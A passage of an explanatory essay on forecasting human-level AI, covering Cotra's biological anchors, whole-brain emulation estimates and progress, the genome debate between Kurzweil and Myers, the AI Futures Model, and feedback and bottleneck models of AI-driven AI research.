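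### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also used the brain to forecast AI. Whereas Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation it would take to train one, which means producing it by having a network learn from examples. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train.

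Nobody knew how many operations a system with human abilities would need, so Cotra made several guesses, which she called biological anchors. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied the length of the tasks the system had to learn, from seconds to years. The most extreme anchor was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the results and calculated when a developer could afford that much training, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s.

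In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that this forecast's date was about twenty years too late. He also concluded that the strange anchors had done the forecast little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, would hardly have changed the result.

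The large error was underestimating progress in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable system with less computation. Cotra expected this efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but it improved by about 200 per cent, tripling every year. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for more general systems, because researchers could not work directly on a standard that no system had yet reached. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

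Cotra's figures for better algorithms, more spending and cheaper chips together implied that the effective computation behind the largest systems would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, though that figure also counts changes in the length of training runs, which she had left out. In 2023 Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median date moved to 2030.

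If effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the forecast by only about three years. Spending cannot keep rising fast enough to sustain that rate, but even with constant spending, algorithms that triple in efficiency each year and chips that improve by 49 per cent a year would make up a thousandfold shortfall in under five years. Kurzweil's estimate of eight years may therefore be too pessimistic, because it left out progress in software.

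Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that no steady trend in efficiency would capture, so he predicted an earlier date than Cotra's. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date. As of early 2026, though, researchers had not found such an approach, and progress had come mainly from the growth in computation that Cotra set out to measure.

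### Why matching the brain's hardware is not enough

Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. By that estimate, the fastest supercomputers had overtaken the brain by 2012, when the American machine Titan reached 17.59 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure noted by the blogger Reilly and about 1.8 times Kurzweil's. Kurzweil had correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach this level early in the decade. But this computing power had not produced human-level AI. No one could have a conversation with Titan, and the landmark AI program of 2012, AlexNet, sorted photographs into categories.

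In the same book, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and describes the software as even more critical. He gives a kilogram of rock as an extreme example of computing power without organisation. If its atoms' changes of state are counted as calculations, the rock performs about 10⁴² per second, but it does no useful computing.

Learning also takes computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a program as capable as a person might therefore be far too slow to train it. The computer would also need enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy.

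Hardware still affects how soon the software arrives. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, notes that good ideas for neural networks from the 1990s were impractical on the computers of the time but led to rapid progress once researchers could run them on graphics chips. Cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments, and training uses computing to produce software directly. This supports Kurzweil's view that software follows hardware, but not any particular delay between them. He allowed about a decade, from brain-level hardware for $1,000 around 2020 to human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

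The comparison with the brain also assumes that operations per second are a meaningful measure of what brains do. If thinking is not computation at all, no number of operations is equivalent to a brain, and the calculation has no figure to start from. A machine might still match people at research by methods of its own, but the brain could not then be used to estimate when. Kurzweil thought the software would arrive on time because scientists would learn it by studying the brain.

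## Forecasts from copying the brain

Researchers could base software on the brain in two ways. One is reverse engineering, in which they work out the brain's principles and write programs that use them, as Kurzweil expects. The other is whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does, even if nobody understands why it works. Both depend on the physics premise more than forecasts from growth curves or price trends do, because a copy of the brain's physical parts will think only if thinking is something those parts do.

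### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for emulation in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concluded that AI, by which he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, would exist within centuries unless something got in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He thought it more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

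The first premise is a version of the physics premise. Chalmers counts something as a machine if it is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to fit that description, and he thinks the brain does too. The premise is close to ontological reduction, but it does not require explanatory reduction.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so a big enough computer could emulate a brain by simulating its smallest parts. This argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. The third premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation behaves like the brain it copies.

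Because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, he can also set aside the objection from Searle and the philosopher Ned Block that an emulation might have no mind. He thinks they are wrong, but his argument, like Good's, does not depend on whether they are.

Chalmers answers Penrose differently. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a physical mechanism. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial device that used the same processes, since the idea of a singularity does not require the AI to be a computer. This reply saves the conclusion, but if Penrose is right, simulation no longer supports the second premise, and forecasters cannot use the falling price of computing to predict when the new device will arrive.

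Chalmers thinks the most important objection is that the brain is not a mechanism at all. According to a strong form of dualism, something nonphysical, such as consciousness, changes what the brain does. If engineers could neither emulate nor create it, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. Although he does not consider the matter settled, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not emulate the role of consciousness, even if it does affect behaviour.

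If the argument is right, emulating a brain would produce a machine about as intelligent as the person copied. A more accurate emulation would not be more intelligent, so Chalmers concludes that emulation alone does not lead beyond human-level intelligence. Emulated researchers might get further by running on faster hardware, working in large groups or modifying themselves. But an intelligence explosion would need a method of building minds whose users could keep improving it.

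### Scan, interpret, simulate

The best-known plan for emulation came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) divides the work into three steps.

The first is to scan a brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Most workshop participants thought the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of the thinnest nerve fibres.

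Next, software traces each neuron through the images from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and identifies the cell types. It also has to estimate what the images do not show directly, such as the strength of each synapse.

Finally, a computer simulates the result and connects it to a virtual body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model needs.

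Copying the brain requires little understanding of it as a whole. Modellers need to know what the parts are, how they connect and what rule each part follows from moment to moment. If synchronised waves of firing turn out to matter for thought, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce them without anyone programming them in.

Practical whole-brain emulation requires what physicists call scale separation, a level of detail below which modellers can ignore what happens. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by copying how it handles bits, without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain is like turbulent water. So even if the brain is entirely physical, emulating it is practical only if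 modellers can ignore most of its physical detail.

### How the date depends on detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at each level of detail, then projected when $1 million would buy it. They used a fast trend based on supercomputers and a slower one based on ordinary computers. The last column below shows the projection recalculated from Epoch AI's measured chip prices, using the same assumptions as the earlier recalculation of Kurzweil's dates.

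| Most detailed feature in the model | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend | Measured chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2054 |
| Small molecules, including chemical signals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2071 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 | 2077 |
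| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 | 2083 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 | 2100 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 | 2173 |

Most workshop participants expected the right level to lie somewhere in the first three rows. Even within that range, the computing requirement grows ten-million-fold and the forecast date becomes 25 to 45 years later. Adding proteins delays it by only another four to six years, but if single molecules matter, the date falls in the twenty-second century or later. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no estimate for a model that includes quantum interactions.

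They concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons is enough. Going by measured prices, a sufficiently powerful computer would not cost as little as $1 million until slightly after mid-century, but a project with $1 billion could afford one about 17 years sooner, in the late 2030s.

All of these dates are for hardware. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ synapses, the numbers Sandberg and Bostrom assume for a human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The program generated the connections as it ran, so the model was not a copy of a human brain.

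### The genome argument

Kurzweil responds to worries about detail by arguing that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself. He says the genome contains the design and holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once its many repetitions are compressed. The finished brain is about a billion times more complex, according to Kurzweil in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. In 2010 he estimated how much code the design would amount to. The genome's three billion pairs of chemical letters come to about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million. If half of that describes the brain, the design takes 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

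PZ Myers, the biologist who had criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome contains no such design. He describes the genome as a collection of molecular tools with rules for when cells use them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so anyone starting from the genome would have to simulate all of that development. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein active in the brain, which amounts to about 12 bytes of code by Kurzweil's method. But biologists could not work out its function from its sequence, and had to find it by altering proteins and measuring the effects on others.

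Myers added that nobody had even solved the problem of predicting how a protein folds from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins in 2020 by learning from known structures. But Myers correctly forecast that by 2020 nobody would be able to compute everything an unknown protein does from its sequence.

Kurzweil answered that he had used the genome only to estimate how much design the brain contains, and had never proposed building a brain from it. He also pointed out that much of the brain's structure is repeated. In the cerebellum, for example, a module of four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the two men agree that nobody can reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone. Kurzweil had already addressed the point about development in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where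 he described the genome as specifying processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. He estimated there that the brain's connections hold a million times more information than the genome.

This did not satisfy Myers, who objected that a small genome does not limit the brain's complexity if other information enters during development. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compares Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in a chip and concluding that its software must be simple. He also argues that neurons of the same type differ in important ways that the genome does not specify.

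Myers is right about the adult brain, because a genome does nothing outside a living cell and a person spends decades taking in information through the senses. Kurzweil's number makes more sense as a rough limit on what evolution had to specify to get a brain that can learn. Even then, a short specification can be very hard to find, and knowing that it is short does not help much.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated that specifying the target of one synapse among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, a full wiring list would need almost 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, several hundred thousand times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit on the genome's capacity the "genomic bottleneck". In 2024, Zador and colleagues imitated the bottleneck by training a small artificial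 network to generate the connections of a much larger one, compressing those connections by several orders of magnitude. On some tasks, the large network performed almost as well without any training of its own as a fully trained network did.

This supports Kurzweil's view that a compact description can produce a capable network. It gives less support to his timetable, because Zador's group found their compact rules by training networks and did not have to discover the rules brains use.

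### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a large institute for brain research, argued with the computer scientist Mark Greaves that Kurzweil's schedule needs a huge and unlikely acceleration in neuroscience. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) say that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They call this the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they add that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

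AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into three routes to the necessary software. Researchers could understand the brain, duplicate it or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. They doubted that researchers could duplicate the brain without understanding it, because a scan does not show how the parts behave. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

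Kurzweil replied within weeks in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), complaining that Allen had ignored the answers in his 2005 book to the charge that the brain is too complicated. He again pointed out that the genome is too small to specify a unique design for every circuit. He also compared neuroscience with the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced only about 1 per cent of the genome halfway through its schedule and still finished on time, because its output kept doubling. In an earlier list of answers to critics, reposted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he argued that the processing in a brain region is often simpler than the neurons that make it up.

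The genome project is a better comparison for collecting brain data than for understanding it. Researchers sequencing the genome knew what a finished genome would look like and could count how much was left. AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves offered no comparable measure for brain science, so readers could not tell from their article whether slow progress would be too slow to meet the forecasts.

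*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best recordings of neural activity capture about a hundred times more data per second than in 2008. The cost of mapping one neuron's connections fell from about $16,500 in the first complete map, of a roundworm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Data collection has therefore improved exponentially, as Kurzweil expected. Small animals offer the easiest way to judge whether progress then slows in going from data to a working model.

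### The worm, the fly and the mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. But its signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. The modellers also lacked measurements for most of the channels that carry electric current into and out of the cells, so they used values from other species.

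In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, detailed models of 136 neurons control a virtual worm that senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, and the worm's movement changes what it senses next. The team checked the models of five neurons against electrical recordings. The wiring diagram did not include the strengths of the connections, so the team adjusted them until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together about as much as in a real worm. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a moderate match to the data the team used for fitting, and it does not show how well the model predicts new data.

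The diagram also leaves out some of the ways neurons signal to each other. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response of the others, testing more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often did not travel as predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. They also cite evidence that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

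Researchers can also train a model on recordings of neural activity without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and a complete map of a female's brain appeared in 2024. Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, used the map that year with colleagues to model almost the whole brain. They treated all neurons as identical simple units and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions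 tested. This is surprisingly good for such a crude model, but the tests covered feeding and grooming, which are reflex-like behaviours with fairly direct circuits. The simulated brain has no activity until someone stimulates it, and it does not learn.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the map, but it did not show how each type of cell responds to its inputs, so they filled this in by training the network to detect motion in videos. The resulting responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The method worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Emulation was supposed to need little knowledge of that kind, and nobody has it for most of the human brain.

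Researchers have mapped only a cubic millimetre of the mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the automatic tracing. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A related model, published in 2025, predicts how such neurons will respond to kinds of video absent from its training data, but it was trained on recordings of activity, not on the wiring. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it is a simulation, which matches outputs, rather than an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them.

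So there is a real constraint on brain emulation, though it has not stopped progress. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, and thought the most likely limits on large-scale work were computing power and money for scanning. A single graphics chip can now run a simple model of an insect's entire nervous system, but no model reproduces the full behaviour of even the worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data. Nobody has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time.

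The same summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. This may be optimistic, since its authors hope to attract funding. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Cost estimates for the mouse show how uncertain such dates are. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, as Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Better AI tracing has since cut the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre.

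### Copying a particular person

A brain emulation could behave like a typical human without reproducing any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the two as separate goals, and reproducing a particular person is harder because the emulation must keep that person's memories and habits.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that it may be impossible to copy a person exactly. He starts from the no-cloning theorem, a result in physics showing that no procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state. People can still copy a computer file, because its bits do not depend on the exact quantum state of the hardware. Aaronson asks whether the information in a brain is equally independent of the brain's quantum state. If tiny quantum events sometimes decide whether a channel in a neuron opens, and this in turn changes whether the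 cell fires, then a scan might never capture enough to predict what the person will do. He presents this as a speculation that future experiments could support or refute.

Sandberg and Bostrom have a partial answer. They allow for noise in the brain, and ask only that an emulation behave within the range that the original might have shown under the same noise. Such a copy could choose differently from the original and still be recognisably the same character. That might not satisfy someone hoping to survive by uploading. But Aaronson's suggestion does not count against machine intelligence, because an intelligent machine does not have to predict any particular person.

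### Applying the dependence test

Forecasts that the first human-level AI will be a brain emulation depend most on the physics premise, but only in its ontological sense, that living things are wholly physical. These forecasts would be wrong if thought required a nonphysical ingredient that engineers could not emulate or create. They do not require biology to be explainable from physics, because modellers can measure how a neuron behaves without deriving that behaviour from physical laws.

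If instead the brain is physical but does something no algorithm can, a computer can't emulate it. Chalmers's artificial device remains possible, but there is no forecast date for it. If the brain is computable but an emulation has to include proteins or single molecules, the conclusion still holds, but the forecast date is later by a few decades or by more than a century.

A singularity does not have to begin with an emulation, however. The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks that learned from text, images and computer code. Early neural networks were based on a simplified model of the neuron, but nobody made today's systems by scanning a brain or working out its principles. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Today's systems were built without that understanding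 and do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, so the complexity brake on neuroscience no longer seems to hold back AI.

Some people now look to emulation as a way to make the arrival of superintelligence safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks whether emulated people could do this by supplying more human thinking that others can trust. They would have to arrive in time to help, and the AI systems that might arrive first do not depend on copying a brain.

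## Forecasts from AI that does AI research

To predict when more powerful AI will arrive, most forecasters now look at how fast AI is improving and how much of the research behind it AI already does, rather than at the brain. Their argument is Good's intelligence explosion with a narrower starting point, software that can do AI research.

### The AI Futures Model

A leading example is the AI Futures Model, by a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The model, which they updated in August 2026, forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

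To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters must estimate how far present systems are from it. They have three ways of doing this, which they call anchors.

One measure used in these forecasts is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the test had few tasks hard enough for the new model, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. And no one knows what time horizon would let a company do without programmers.

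Another anchor is coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. Here the forecasters find it easier to guess what the milestone would require, but present uplift is hard to measure. METR's trials with developers gave figures between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes problems with the method. Developers who expect AI to help them a lot are reluctant to join a trial where they may have to work without it, which lowers the measured uplift. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

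The remaining anchor is the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company devotes to its customers.

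The forecasters give uplift the most weight, and a simple version of that calculation uses three numbers from Kokotajlo. He estimates that uplift is now 2, where 1 means no speed-up. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and he thinks that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

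The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's numbers at a time. The alternatives are his lower bound for present uplift, the figure from Anthropic's survey, the survey's implied doubling time after correcting for one unusually strong model, and the uplift at which the full model places the milestone.

| Change to the calculation | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
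| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Even if AI hardly helps programmers today, the forecast date is less than two years later, because the calculation assumes that the excess will keep doubling. There is little evidence for that assumption, mainly staff surveys covering seven months and other researchers' impressions.

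The forecasters have doubts about their own forecasts. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the three anchors gave almost the same date, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that fit what they already believed. Lifland gives later dates than the model does, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. An earlier version of the model predicted a similar milestone for December 2028 when his own estimate was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He also worries that developers may run short of training data. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. All their dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows and that no government slows them down.

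### How feedback changes the pace

Programming is only part of AI research, so an Automated Coder would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. A simple model describes what happens at a company with a fixed number of chips once AI can do all of the research.

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to the level of the software. But discoveries also become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research, r, measure how fast this happens: software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the level of software and R is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units

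S = Rʳ and dR/dt = S

Doubling S requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. The AI researchers supply that effort twice as fast, because the previous doubling doubled their number. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, this factor is 0.89 and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows down, even though AI does all the work and the amount of AI grows every year. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

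| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |

With r at 1.2, growth in the model is hyperbolic, and software becomes infinitely good after 9.2 years. That cannot happen, so r must fall at some point as software approaches the best that the chips can support. The model does not estimate how far away that point is.

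The length of the first doubling matters as well as r. If AI researchers were fast enough to complete it in one month, every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long. Even with r at 0.7, software would then improve 32-fold in ten months, before the slowdown became severe. People living through those months might well call them a singularity, although progress would already be slowing.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how many times software efficiency doubled over some period with how many times cumulative research effort doubled. Estimates vary with the kind of software, and Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth reviewed the evidence for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and concluded that r is more likely to be above 1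 than below it. Forethought's later modelling that year used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows for both an explosion and a rapid slowdown, so the data available in 2025 could not show which to expect.

### Computing as a bottleneck

The feedback model treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training networks, which requires chips. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking while the number of chips stays the same, ideas may accumulate faster than researchers can test them.

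How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If the two are equally important, so that research progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing, four times the labour with the same computing brings only twice the progress. In the feedback model, doubling software then speeds up research by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Forethought's central estimate of r, 1.2, would not be enough if it was calculated from years when labour and computing both grew, without allowing for that.

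The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labour and computing is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much labour is added. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion on existing chips. A second model assumed that realistic experiments need more computing each year because the largest training runs keep growing. It gave about zero, which would prevent an explosion. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

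*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small experiments miss much of the gain from better algorithms. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested important innovations from that period on small networks, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, so some apparent progress in software may need growing computing power to have its full effect.

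Someone could accept that computing is a serious constraint and still expect a large acceleration. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments, and AI might find ways of learning from small experiments that people have missed. None of this is certain. Companies also keep buying chips, so assuming a fixed supply overstates the constraint they face at present.

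### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that growth in intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people. Thorstad argues that this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given the strong evidence it needs. He then gives reasons to expect the growth to slow.

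One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the same figures imply a high r. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold increase in research effort amounts to only about four doublings. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far more than the feedback model needs. Progress kept its pace because the industry hired more researchers, and if chips could have done the research, progress would have accelerated. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without preventing an explosion, though the example does not show that software has equally high returns.

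Thorstad also argues that large improvements in computing produce only modest improvements in what computers can do. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in performance. A machine that made itself a thousand times faster might therefore become only a little more intelligent. But whether gains look steady or exponential depends on the scale used. Chess programs gain rating points at a steady rate, but every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the odds grow exponentially. Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence with which to decide which description is right. Forecasters who use the feedback model need to know how much research the machine gets done, which researchers can measure without defining intelligence.

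Thorstad's remaining points concern bottlenecks and physical limits. They are hard to dispute in general, since any growth must eventually stop, but they do not show whether growth will stop soon after machines reach human ability or long after. His case is strongest against anyone who expects an explosion unless someone disproves it, and weaker against a forecaster whose range for r includes values that would not produce one.

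### The task hardest to automate

Economists raise a related objection. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive over the past two centuries, but growth in the economy as a whole did not speed up to match, because people spent a growing share of their money on things that had not improved as much. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this point to AI in 2017, arguing that growth may depend less on the tasks machines do very well than on essential tasks that remain hard to improve.

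Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that is not sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes ten times as fast. Making the AI cleverer at its share does not help any further. Going a hundred times as fast would require automating 99 per cent of the work.

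Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's AI was writing four-fifths of the company's production code, and that the time people needed to review that code had become the constraint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was shipping eight times as much code as before. Estimates of how much faster the company's AI was improving are much lower, at around two times.

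A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that such a limit is temporary. Once a task becomes the bottleneck, a company has a strong incentive to move people and money to it and to train AI to do it. AI systems have already begun to review code, for example. Aghion and his co-writers accept that growth could become explosive if machines took over every task involved in producing ideas. The AI Futures Model assumes that machines will eventually take over at least the coding tasks. The dispute is therefore about whether people will continue to do some part of AI research for a long time. Choosing which problems are worth working on is an obvious candidate, but neither side can use economic theory to settle whether it will remain a human task.

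### Declarations and measurements in 2026

The leaders who declared the singularity under way in 2026 meant different things by it. Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk had been making a similar claim since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of standing in its foothills. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains that his October speech to the International Monetary Fund grew out of evidence that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. That is evidence of ability, not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centres.

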